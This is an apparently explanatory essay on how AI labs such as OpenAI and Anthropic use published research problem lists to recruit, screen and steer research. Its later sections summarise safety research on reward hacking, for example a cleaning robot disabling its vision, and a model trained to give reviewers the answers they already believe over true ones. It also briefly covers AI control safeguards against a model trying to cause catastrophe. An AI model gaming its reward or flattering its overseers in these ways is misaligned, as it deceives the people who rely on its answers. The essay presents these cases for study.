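# Requests for Research: how AI labs use published problem lists to recruit and to steer research

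## What a published problem list is and how it could lead to a hire

AI labs sometimes publish research problems they have not solved and invite anyone to try them. OpenAI did so in 2016 and 2018, under the title Requests for Research. The 2018 list recommended the problems to newcomers who wanted to enter the field and to practitioners who wanted to sharpen their skills, and added in brackets that "it's also a great way to get a job at OpenAI". The post ended with an invitation to apply. OpenAI did not say how many people it had hired this way or how solving a problem would lead to a job offer.

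A problem list is a public document in which a lab names unsolved research questions and invites outsiders to work on them. In July 2016, three of OpenAI's leaders named four problems in *Special projects* (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016), including detecting whether somebody was secretly using a breakthrough AI system. But this was a job advertisement arranged by problem, since they asked experts who wanted to start on one to apply for a job and do the work at OpenAI. With Requests for Research, the work came first, and the job, if there was one, came afterwards.

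### Four forms

The simplest form is the bare list, which offers problems and some advice. OpenAI's *Requests for Research* began as an online repository on June 7, 2016. OpenAI asked anyone who solved a problem to write up the method and submit a link. It accepted several solutions to the same problem if they differed materially, and it also wanted to hear about failed attempts. A solver could expect a link on the page and perhaps some publicity, but not money or supervision. Anthropic published a bare list in 2025, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. Members of its alignment team described the open problems they thought were important, for researchers who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe but did not know what work a developer would find useful.

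A lab can also offer grants for work on its listed problems. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they surpass human abilities, and in *Superalignment Fast Grants* it listed the research directions it most wanted to fund. Awards to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals ran from $100,000 to $2 million, and applicants needed no experience in the subject. Grants let a lab pay for research without hiring the researchers.

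Pairing a problem list with a fellowship brings outsiders into closer contact with the lab. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement for people who are not the lab's employees, usually with a mentor from the lab. Anthropic, for example, sends applicants for the Anthropic Fellows Program to its 2025 list for topics.

In a scored contest, the lab narrows its question to one task, then scores and ranks the entries. OpenAI ran a contest like this in the spring of 2026, called Parameter Golf, which asked entrants for the best language model that would fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI wrote in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that finding talent was one of the goals.

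These forms differ most in how much the lab spends on each outsider and how much it learns about them. A lab that only publishes a list learns just what people choose to send in, while a fellowship lets the lab's own researchers watch someone work.

### Where the name comes from

The title "Requests for Research" probably comes from Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches very young companies. In August 2009 the firm announced that it would issue a "Request for Startups" with each funding round. Wordyard reported in *Y Combinator's Request for Startups in Journalism* (2009) that the first was about the future of journalism. Caldwell (2024), a partner at the firm, calls these requests a Y Combinator tradition. Sam Altman became the firm's president in 2014 and announced an updated set that September in *New Requests for Startups* (2014). In December 2015 the firm presented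 OpenAI, which Altman had co-founded, as the first group affiliated with its research arm (Y Combinator, *OpenAI*, 2015). Six months later OpenAI opened the Requests for Research repository.

OpenAI did not explain the title there, and funders have long used the phrase "request for proposals", so the borrowing is an inference from the dates and people involved, though it seems a fairly safe one.

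The two organisations described the value of a response quite differently. Y Combinator wrote in *Requests for Startups* (2020) that a response would "never be the deciding factor in who we fund", because the people mattered more than the idea. Before the requests existed, the firm's co-founder, Paul Graham, wrote in *Startup Ideas We'd Like to Fund* (2008) that once an investor says publicly that it wants a certain idea, the investor can no longer tell whether a team was already thinking about the idea or has simply learned what to say.

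OpenAI could promise more because it asked for working solutions to research problems. At least in 2018, a solution took days or weeks of effort and left behind code that a researcher could inspect, whereas anyone can copy a business idea into an application form in a minute. In Buyouts' *Y Combinator seeks startups in new ways*, a news report on the 2009 requests, Dylan Rosario, the founder of another startup incubator, objected that an investor who hands out ideas becomes "an R&D lab hiring people", which is a different business from investing but the one OpenAI was already in.

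### What a list could do

If a lab hires someone who worked on its published problem list, the list could have contributed to the hire in several ways. More than one may apply to the same person.

The list could have attracted someone who had not thought of applying. A capable physicist or a self-taught programmer may assume that a famous lab hires only people with doctorates in machine learning. An open invitation to newcomers, next to a remark about jobs, counters that assumption. It gives such a reader a reason to get in touch, even if they learn no new skill from the list.

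A list could also lead to a hire by training the person. In the 2016 repository, OpenAI observed that newcomers could easily find material on the latest techniques but had a harder time knowing which problems were worth the effort. A good problem with a stated difficulty and a few hints partly addresses this. But the lab may not benefit, because a reader who becomes a competent researcher this way can take a job at a competitor or stay at a university.

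Screening means using a task to tell strong candidates from weak ones. A problem list used this way shows the lab how able a person already is, without making them more able. OpenAI has used screening more openly in recent years. In its job posting *Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Early Career Cohort*, OpenAI says it is looking for students and recent graduates who have shown their ability in elite competitions and challenges, because many of its strongest researchers first stood out in mathematics or programming contests.

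Finally, a list can move research towards the lab's questions even if the lab hires nobody. Graham gave a version of this motive in 2009, when he told Buyouts that if his firm noticed problems that someone should work on, "we can't sit on them forever". Offering money strengthens this effect. In September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for outside studies of how AI affects teenagers (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). It said it would judge proposals partly on how well they complemented its internal research agenda, and that it might prefer studies involving ChatGPT. Reviewers would also consider whether a project could produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favoured AI companies. Grant recipients must send OpenAI a final report. Nothing in the offer concerns jobs, so counting hires would not measure what the programme achieves.

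### Screening in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a solved problem could tell a lab. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 2% of the people who read a list are people the lab would want to hire if it knew everything about them. Half of these solve a problem. Of the remaining 98%, only 1% do. Write $H$ for "the lab would hire this reader" and $S$ for "this reader solved a problem". Then

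$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + 0.0098} \approx 0.51$$

Suppose a problem list has 10,000 readers, and the lab would want to hire 200 of them. If 100 of those 200 send in a solution, and 98 of the other 9,800 readers do too, the lab receives 198 solutions, about 51% of them from people it would want to hire. To find one such person, it would have to interview an average of 50 readers chosen at random, but only about two of the people who sent in solutions.

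That is a large gain, but on these numbers a solution justifies an interview, not an offer, because the lab would still turn down almost half the solvers. The lab learns much less from a missing solution. The 9,802 readers who sent nothing include 100 hireable people, so the chance that a reader is hireable falls only from 2% to about 1% if they send no solution. A lab that required a solution would miss half the people it wants to hire.

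The 51% chance that a solver is hireable depends on the share of hireable readers and on the ratio between the two groups' solving rates, here 50 to 1. Most readers of a bare list will never attempt a problem, so suppose that only 5% of the hireable readers and 0.1% of the others send in a solution. The ratio is unchanged, so a solver still has a 51% chance of being hireable, but the lab now finds 10 good candidates instead of 100. A list can therefore be an accurate screen and still produce hardly any hires. Prizes, grants and publicity can raise the number of attempts, but they may also lower the ratio by drawing in weak candidates faster than strong ones.

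### What it would mean for the list to cause the hire

None of this arithmetic shows that a list *causes* anyone to get a job. A list caused a hire only if the lab hired the person and would not have done so if the list had never existed. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly.

Kevin Frans tried some of OpenAI's problems while he was in high school, as he told his school newspaper, the *Gunn Oracle*, in "Senior Kevin Frans Pursues Opportunities in Artificial Intelligence." When he got stuck, he emailed John Schulman, a researcher at OpenAI, and the two began to correspond. Frans later applied for an internship and got it after a day-long interview.

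One of the problems Frans worked on concerned TRPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which means training a program by trial and error with a reward for good outcomes. Judging by its subject, the request was *Parallel TRPO*, in which OpenAI asked for a version that would spread the work over several computers and finish 15 times faster than an existing program. In *Speeding Up TRPO Through Parallelization and Parameter Adaptation*, Frans describes splitting the collection of experience among five processes on a single five-core machine, which alone could give at most a fivefold gain, and adding a rule that adjusted the algorithm's settings during training. He reported a clear speed-up but did not claim a factor of 15. His website lists *Meta-Learning Shared Hierarchies* (2017), which he wrote with Ho, Schulman and other colleagues. In a note below that entry, he says he never finished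 a paper on the TRPO work but had slides on it from a talk he gave during his OpenAI interview.

The list gave Frans a project, a reason to write to Schulman and something to present. This is a very direct path from a listed problem to a lab, although it led to an internship rather than a permanent job, and he may not have solved the problem as the request stated it. But Frans had also taught himself image recognition and written a program that coloured line drawings. A teenager with that record might well have applied to OpenAI anyway and talked about the drawings. The list plausibly made the difference, but his account isn't enough to establish that.

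Comparing many people who solved a problem with many who did not can mislead because of a selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from who entered them rather than from what was done to them. In the example of the 10,000 invented readers, suppose the lab ignores its own list and hires through ordinary applications, taking one in ten of the hireable readers and none of the others. It then hires 10 of the 198 solvers, about 5%, and 10 of the 9,802 non-solvers, about 0.1%. Solvers are roughly fifty times as likely to be hired, even though the list had no effect. Anyone who saw only the hiring rates would conclude that the list was very effective.

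A published problem list can help one person get hired without increasing the total number of people hired. OpenAI planned to hire a small cohort of junior researchers in June 2026, and *Parameter Golf* presented the company's contest as a way for exceptional entrants to stand out. If the size of the cohort was fixed, the contest could only change who was hired.

The lists are good evidence of what a lab wanted and promised, but not of what happened afterward. Traced cases like Frans's can show the steps from a problem to a job. However, successes are much easier to find than failures, because newspapers do not interview the people who solved a problem and never heard back.

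Programme figures, unlike single stories, give the share of participants who were hired. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time. However, when it advertised the fellowship, Anthropic asked for people who would be interested in a full-time role there, so it was selecting partly for the outcome that the figure measures.

Scored contests produce a public ranking that includes the people who lost. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reports that OpenAI said top performers in Parameter Golf might receive interview invitations. If OpenAI also published whom it invited and whom it hired, researchers could compare entrants just above the cutoff for an invitation with those just below it, who should be nearly as good.

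Researchers who study science funding and prize contests in other fields have made comparisons of that kind. In some studies, people received the offer at random, which removes the selection effect because abler people were no more likely to get it. These studies are less directly relevant to AI labs, because the participants were not trying to get a job at one and most of the organisations that ran the programmes were not looking for employees.

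## OpenAI's lists of 2016 and 2018 as a record of its priorities

OpenAI rated the 14 problems on its archived 2016 list for difficulty from 1 to 3, giving three problems a 1, nine a 2 and two a 3. Nine of the 14 are about reinforcement learning. Three of those concern Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and two concern TRPO. For four of the other five, OpenAI wanted programs that could turn a picture of a formula into LaTeX (the typesetting code behind it), write code from a description, generate jokes, or learn procedures such as sorting from partial records of how they run. The fifth was "Inverse DRAW", an untried design for a model that generates images or text piece by piece.

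Some of the 14 problems came from outside OpenAI. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/requests-for-research issues and pull requests*, a log of the repository's discussions and proposed changes, lists outsiders' proposals for the code-writing problem, the sorting problem and a "comedian neural network". The log marks these proposals as closed without recording whether OpenAI accepted them, but all three subjects are in the archive. Nine of the other 11 problems (82%) are about reinforcement learning, compared with 64% of the full list, so OpenAI's own interests were narrower than the archive suggests.

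The log also contains two 2016 threads about a problem called "Spam the Spammers", which is no longer in the archive. Somebody evidently removed it, but the reason isn't in the thread titles. Schulman proposed the first change in the log, a rewording of one problem "so it's more likely to be solvable". Staff could also edit the list directly without the edits appearing in the log, so they may have added and later removed other problems.

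OpenAI's *Requests for Research 2.0*, the 2018 list, has two warm-up exercises and seven problems rated from two to five stars. The Register's *Google code reckons it's smarter than airlines, AI funding, and lots more* (2018) described them all as mostly related to reinforcement learning, which is a slight overstatement. Three of the seven problems are entirely about reinforcement learning: a multiplayer version of the game Snake, a way for copies of an agent on different machines to pool what they learn, and a study of regularization (techniques that stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data). Two more, on transfer between games and on linear attention, are partly about it. One of the remaining two is about generating altered copies of training examples. The other, the only problem with five stars, is about a program that proves inequalities from mathematical olympiads.

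OpenAI introduced the seven problems as ones that had come up "in the course of our research", a line that appears in PulseAugur's *Requests for Research 2.0*. If that is how they arose, the list is closer to a set of problems left over from ongoing projects than to a ranking of what OpenAI thought most important.

Later in February 2018, OpenAI published nine more problems, the "HER edition", in *Ingredients for robotics research*. HER, or hindsight experience replay, lets a robot learn from failure. If the robot pushes a puck to the wrong spot, the algorithm treats that spot as though it had been the target. All nine problems are about reinforcement learning. They accompanied a single software release, so the counts below leave them out.

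### Three of the problems

One of the two hardest problems of 2016 was to make TRPO, short for trust region policy optimization, learn from less data. An agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into probabilities for its possible actions. Training makes the actions that worked well more likely. But if one update changes the policy too much, performance can collapse, and the agent then collects its next data with a bad policy. TRPO therefore limits the size of each update. Writing $\theta$ for the network's parameters, it looks for

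$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ turned out in situation $s$ than the old policy's average, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and $\delta$ is the limit on that difference. The estimates are only reliable close to the old policy, so TRPO discards its data after each update and collects more. This makes it dependable, but it needs a lot of data.

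OpenAI wanted a version that needed a third of the experience and ended with the same average reward, and it had to work on every MuJoCo task in Gym. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and Gym is OpenAI's collection of standard test environments for agents. Ideally, the solver would use the same settings for every task. *Parallel TRPO*, the request that Frans worked on, aimed to save time instead. A program can finish sooner on 20 computers while using just as much experience. In another request, OpenAI gave a reason for caring about experience, predicting that it would in the long run be "very expensive relative to computation".

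OpenAI's 2018 transfer problem lays out an experiment step by step. The solver first trains 11 agents to play 11 Atari video games well, then records 10,000 stretches of play from each agent, of 1,000 steps each. Next, the solver trains a generative model, one that learns to produce data like its training data, on the recordings from 10 of the games. OpenAI suggested a Transformer, the type of neural network now behind most language models. Finally, the solver trains the model further (fine-tunes it) on the 11th game and measures how much the first 10 helped. OpenAI didn't specify a comparison, but the natural one is the same model trained on the 11th game alone. OpenAI also asked how large the model had to be for the earlier training to help, and what happened with a tenth or a hundredth of the data from the last game.

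Any careful result would answer this question, including a finding that the first 10 games did not help. OpenAI had proposed a similar test in 2016, in which one network would train on all but one of a set of simulated bodies to see whether it then learned the last one faster. In 2018 OpenAI proposed answering much the same question with a generative model of recorded behaviour.

Linear attention needs some algebra. As a Transformer reads a sequence, it computes three lists of numbers for each item: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process item $t$, it compares that item's query with the keys of all the items so far and averages their values, giving more weight to the better matches. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output is

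$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

This weighting is called softmax. The model has to keep every earlier key and value and go through all of them at each step, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without the exponential and the denominator, the sum can be rearranged:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

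The matrix $S_t$ holds all the information the model keeps from the sequence so far. Its size doesn't grow with the sequence, so each step takes the same amount of computation. OpenAI wanted this for reinforcement learning, where running an ordinary Transformer over an agent's long history at every move would be impractical.

A matrix of fixed size has limited capacity. If each key has 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can be fully distinct (at right angles to one another), so the memories of a sequence of thousands of items start to interfere. OpenAI hinted that much longer keys and values could help, and thought they were possible without many extra parameters. The solver's model had to be about the same size as an ordinary Transformer and predict text as well, measured in bits per character or word. OpenAI warned that this might be impossible.

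### Making it easier to start

Both lists included problems with known answers for newcomers. The beginners' problem in the 2016 list was to balance a pole on a cart, starting with a policy that has only four parameters, so each experiment takes very little time. One of the 2018 warm-ups was to train a small network with a memory to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The reader would train it first on strings of 50 bits, then on strings of 1 to 50 bits, and explain any difference in the results. The network can probably learn the rule from the short strings and then extend it to longer ones, so the exercise teaches how the choice of data affects training.

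OpenAI also supplied or linked to materials. The joke problem came with 200,000 jokes and the LaTeX problem with a ready-made dataset. For the code-writing problem, one of the outsiders had collected 5,000 examples. OpenAI told readers worried that they could not afford several computers for *Parallel TRPO* that they could simulate them on one processor core. With the HER edition, it released eight simulated robot environments and the code for its own algorithm, so that solvers could try to improve on its results without first reproducing them.

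The difficulty ratings partly measured risk. OpenAI called the LaTeX problem "very non-trivial" but gave it the lowest rating because it knew that existing methods could solve it. It warned that three other problems might have no solution, and described several others as risky or uncertain. Without such warnings, a newcomer who has no experienced supervisor has few ways to learn which problems are risky, and may mistake a dead end for a personal failure. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the technical report behind the HER edition, says that choosing a problem is probably the hardest part of research.

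Credit was less well organised. OpenAI offered to publicize solutions to the 2018 problems and invited readers to tweet videos of their agents playing Snake. In the HER report, it asked solvers to cite the report so that it could track progress. For the 2016 list, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, opened a request to add attribution to every problem, but it was still open years later. The archive therefore doesn't show who wrote most of the problems. Attribution would have helped to distinguish the lab's priorities from one researcher's personal interests.

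None of this paid for computing. Balancing a pole on a cart needs only an ordinary laptop, but the transfer problem needs 11 well-trained agents and 110 million steps of recorded play before the main experiment can begin.

### What OpenAI gave away and what it kept

OpenAI had reasons to share research ideas. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Brockman and Elon Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", as UPI (2024) reported. OpenAI was also too small to pursue every promising idea with its own staff. It spent $11 million in 2016, while Google's DeepMind spent $138 million, according to *OpenAI research overview* (2019).

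The clearest comparison is with *Special projects*, the job advertisement of July 2016. In it, Sutskever and colleagues listed four problems: detecting secret AI systems, building an agent that wins online programming contests, defending against hackers who use AI, and creating a very large simulation in which many long-lived agents learn, discover language and pursue a variety of goals. They were writing for experts and gave no datasets, target scores or difficulty ratings. Each problem looks like it would take a team several years.

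The public list and OpenAI's internal work overlapped in subject. The list already had a problem about writing programs, or soon would, and multiplayer Snake is a small version of a world with many agents. OpenAI seems to have divided the work mainly by size. In an internal email of June 2017, Sutskever reported that each experiment on the simple one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 used more than 1,000 processor cores (OpenAI, 2024). The agents learned by self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. OpenAI kept Dota for its staff and invited outsiders to study self-play with two snakes in the Snake problem.

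OpenAI also kept working on subjects after publishing problems about them. In 2017 it published proximal policy optimization, a simpler relative of TRPO that Schulman and colleagues had developed. With HER, OpenAI's own work came first. It used the method in its robotics work in 2017, then released it the next year with a list of possible improvements. An outsider who took up one of these problems might have been competing with OpenAI's staff or refining work they had already done.

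Two of the special projects, detecting secret AI systems and defending against AI hackers, have no counterpart on either public list. Sutskever and colleagues described both problems in public and did not attribute their absence from the lists to secrecy or sensitivity, though either might explain it. On the forum Hacker News, *Special projects* got 235 points and one submission of the 2016 list got 6, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. Points there depend heavily on timing, and the list did eventually find readers. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/requests-for-research* recorded almost 1,700 bookmarks and about 600 copies of the repository by 2024.

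### The lists beside OpenAI's goals and papers

On June 20, 2016, thirteen days after creating the repository, OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals. The first was to build a measure of how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in many environments. The other three were to build a robot that does housework, an agent that follows complex instructions in ordinary language and asks for clarification when they are ambiguous, and a single agent that can play a wide variety of games.

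The 2016 list fits the first and last of OpenAI's four goals well. OpenAI planned to build its measure out of Gym environments, and it specified Gym in seven of the nine reinforcement learning problems. Outsiders who took up those problems would also learn to use OpenAI's toolkit, then only a few months old. In three problems, OpenAI wanted one group of settings to work across many tasks, a step towards a single agent that can do them all. The robot appears only indirectly, through simulated bodies. Language is almost missing, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have contributed a problem about conversation or instructions, although an agent that could handle both was one of the goals.

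The 2018 list matches the staff's work more closely than the 2016 list does. Sutskever's update of June 2017 had five headings: computing power, Dota 2, rapid learning of new games, robotics and self-play. The 2018 list came out about seven months later, with problems on training across many machines, transfer to a new Atari game and self-play in a multiplayer Snake game. The HER edition soon added robotics. Sutskever had written that OpenAI was "not where we want to be" on rapid learning of new games, so the transfer problem looks like a request for help with work that was going badly.

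The emails also fit the remark about jobs. In July 2017 Sutskever planned to grow OpenAI from 55 people to 80 by January 2018 and 120 a year later, because the number of smart people trying out ideas had become the bottleneck. The 2018 list came out near the start of the planned growth from 80 to 120. Recruitment is therefore a plausible motive for the list, but the plan does not show that the list was part of the hiring effort.

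A copy of OpenAI's publications page, *Publications*, lets readers compare the lists with what the lab later published. The table classifies the papers by topic, based on their titles, and counts reinforcement learning, imitation of demonstrations and robot control as one category.

| Year | Papers listed | On reinforcement learning, imitation or robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18 | 7 |
| 2017 | 26 | 22 |
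| 2018 | 30 | 16 |
| 2019 | 16 | 5 |
| 2020 | 8 | 0 |
| 2021 | 9 | 0 |

These figures are rough because some titles are hard to place, three of the 2018 papers also appear under 2017, and the page leaves out some important work, including the first GPT paper. But the pattern is too strong to be an accident of classification. The 2016 list leaned further towards reinforcement learning than that year's papers did, and the papers caught up in 2017. The 2016 list would have been a good forecast for 2017, but the 2018 list would have been right for only about a year and then badly wrong, as OpenAI turned to language models.

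The 2018 list contained hints of that turn. Two of its seven problems involved the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced the year before. One of them, the transfer problem, called for training a generative model on plentiful data and fine-tuning it on a little, the same method OpenAI applied to text in June 2018 with the first GPT. But OpenAI presented both problems as ways to get better agents for games and other reinforcement learning tasks, so a careful reader could have identified the method but would probably have guessed the wrong use for it.

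The code-writing problem was the 2016 list's best hint of OpenAI's later work, since in 2021 OpenAI published a paper on language models that write code. But that problem came from an outsider. *Special projects* shows that OpenAI's leaders did want a program that could win programming contests, but they misjudged the order of events. In July 2017 Sutskever expected that within three years AI systems would consistently win such contests and robotics would be "completely solved". Neither had happened by July 2020. Readers are unlikely to predict a lab's direction from its problem list better than the people who wrote the list could.

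### The missing safety problems

None of the 14 problems of 2016, the seven problems and two warm-ups of 2018, or the nine problems in the HER edition is about safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, including unintended harm. The nearest is a 2016 problem about balancing several rewards, such as a simulated robot's speed and how hard it hits the ground, but OpenAI presented it as a way to get good performance on all of them. No outsider's proposal in the repository's log has a title about safety either.

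OpenAI did have an interest in AI safety. Two weeks after creating the repository, it announced a separate list of safety problems that its researchers had written with Google and two universities. *Concrete AI safety problems* (OpenAI, 2016) expressed hope that more people would take up such work "whether at OpenAI or elsewhere". The two special projects without a public counterpart also concern harm from AI.

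Chance could account for some of the gap. Going by title, five of the 74 papers listed for 2016 to 2018 are clearly about safety or misuse, or about 7%. If OpenAI had drawn its 21 main problems at random from the same mix of subjects, it would have expected one or two on safety, and the probability of getting none would have been

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{74}\right)^{21} \approx 0.23$$

Adding two borderline papers, on attacks against agents and on private data, lowers this figure to about 12%. Researchers do not choose problems for a list at random, and a few reinforcement learning researchers may have written most of these. Still, given these numbers, the absence of safety problems is only weak evidence that OpenAI deliberately kept them off the lists.

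The lists are better evidence of what OpenAI put in front of newcomers than of its priorities as a whole. Safety problems would have suited the format, because OpenAI said that people were already building some of them into Gym, the toolkit that half of the 2016 problems relied on. By 2018 it had also published its own work on training agents from human preferences, which would have been a natural starting point for another request. Yet neither list mentions the safety paper. A beginner who followed OpenAI's advice about which problems were worth the effort would have gone into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

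## What safety problem lists show about the labs that publish them

Six people at four institutions wrote the list of safety problems that OpenAI announced in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a machine-learning research group at Google. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Schulman also edited the first Requests for Research list, so at least one person involved in that list knew the safety problems well.

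### Safety worries as machine-learning tasks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. Most public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought these scenarios led to speculative arguments without much precision, and that researchers could study the underlying failures in ordinary machine learning. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

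If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot can do harm even if it learns perfectly. It may knock over a vase because that is the fastest route and it has no reason to avoid vases (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). Sometimes the designer can recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). The remaining two problems arise even when the objective is right. A robot that experiments with ways of mopping should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use).

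Side effects are a good example of how the authors turned a worry into a technical task. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the room. If $r_t$ is the robot's reward for cleaning at time $t$, $s_t$ the state of the room, $s_0$ its state at the start, $d$ a measure of the distance between two states and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, the robot would maximise the sum of

$$r_t - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

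But this robot would also resist changes that other people make, because they too move the room away from $s_0$. A better comparison is with the state $s_t^{\text{null}}$ that the room would have been in if the robot had stood still:

$$r_t - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_t^{\text{null}})$$

Now the robot is penalized only for changes it causes. But standing still can be harmful, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on the choice of $d$, because one measure would treat a spinning fan as an unchanging part of the room and another would treat it as constant change.

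Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for gaining influence that it could misuse, such as by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment is an existing measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. But empowerment depends more on how precisely the agent can control its surroundings than on how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. If somebody nearby writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum even though its impact may be low. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase now to remove its ability to smash it later.

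A student could test objections like these in a small simulation, which is the restatement's main advantage for drawing machine-learning researchers into safety research. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, conceded that the five problems were minor for the systems of the day but expected them to become important.

The restatement also narrowed the subject. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects but did not cover it. They sorted accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong, which leaves no obvious place for, say, a manager who ignores complaints about a system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for what the original framework did not adequately address in each.

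*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is weak evidence about any single lab's priorities, because its authors came from four institutions and none promised to work on the problems. It did influence what a funder looked for. Karnofsky (2016), in a post of the same title, recommended the paper as a guide to the research that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, would most like to fund. Four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation, so the paper may have reflected the funder's interests as much as it shaped them.

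### Anthropic's list of 2025

Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where Olah now leads interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Anthropic's alignment team collected suggestions from its members for *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* and sorted them into categories. The team compared the list to a "tasting menu" and said it was not comprehensive. Nobody ranked the problems, so an item may reflect one researcher's interest rather than a company decision.

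The list has six main categories. The first two are measuring how capable AI systems are and measuring how well aligned they are, meaning how closely their aims and behaviour match what people want from them. The third is understanding what a model is "thinking" when it produces an answer. The fourth, AI control, covers safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. The fifth, scalable oversight, was also in the 2016 paper. The sixth is adversarial robustness, which means behaving well even on inputs designed to cause bad behaviour. The team added two miscellaneous problems: making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge and preventing the failures that can arise when many AI agents interact.

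The central problem under scalable oversight is a flawed reward. Developers train a model with a reward signal $R$, such as whether human reviewers judge an answer to be correct, but they care about $R^*$, whether the answer is correct. The two coincide on easy questions but can differ on questions at the edge of human knowledge, where nobody can train on $R^*$ because nobody has access to it.

Random mistakes by the reviewers do limited damage. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, at random. Reviewers then approve correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, so training still favours correct answers, though it needs more data.

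Now suppose that the reviewers judge 90% of the questions perfectly but share a false belief about the other 10%. A truthful model and one that gives the reviewers the answers they expect would score as follows:

| | Average $R$ (approval) | Average $R^*$ (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful model | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model that says what reviewers believe | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Training on $R$ favours the second model, and adding reviewers won't help if they share the belief. To get the higher score, however, the model has to predict $R - R^*$, the pattern of the reviewers' mistakes. A weak model can't do that, so the problem may become serious only as models improve. Anthropic's team compared the model to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who learns to write answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are flawed.

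The team wanted methods that use the model itself to turn a flawed signal, $R$, into a new signal, $R'$, that is closer to $R^*$. It suggested creating testbeds with a student model and a known $R^*$. A researcher can hide $R^*$, try to repair $R$ without it, and then use $R^*$ to measure the improvement.

The other approaches under this heading address the same difficulty. In recursive oversight, developers use AI assistants trained on $R$ to produce a better $R'$, and repeat the process. Developers could instead keep the imperfect signal and hope that the model learns the task better than its overseer can judge it. In 2023, for example, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with oversight from the much weaker GPT-2 to see whether GPT-4 would copy GPT-2's mistakes. Developers could also train only on easy problems, where they trust their own judgement, and test the model on hard ones. Finally,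 honest answers may share an identifiable structure inside the model. If developers found it, they could tell whether an answer was honest without knowing the right answer themselves.

Anthropic's 2025 list describes scalable oversight as a harder problem than the 2016 list did. In the 2016 list, the designer could find out the truth by asking a person, but could not ask often. In the 2025 list, the cost of asking is one of three difficulties, and in the hardest case the person's answers are systematically wrong.

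### Whether the list shows what Anthropic leaves to others

Anthropic's team warned readers not to treat the list as a plan of its own work. It did research in some of the areas, but many were directions in which it wanted to see progress and did not "have the capacity to invest in ourselves". A published problem list could therefore be close to the opposite of a research agenda, since it may record work the lab thinks is important but isn't doing.

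A lab has good reason to take the problems where its advantage over outsiders is largest and leave the rest to them. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team chooses problems by comparative advantage. Suppose a lab needs two months to study the inside of its own unreleased model and two months to survey how public models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Outsiders with limited access would need twelve months for the first project and three for the second. The lab is faster at both, but it should do the first and leave the second to outsiders, even if the two matter equally.

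Anthropic's publications allow a rough test. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists safety teams and publications for each large lab. The table sorts 13 Anthropic papers and tools from the review into categories by title. It leaves out the problem list itself and a document published by an outsider. The last column compares the categories with the areas where Anthropic says its fellowship mentors work.

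| Category in Anthropic's list | Anthropic papers and tools | Matching area in the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
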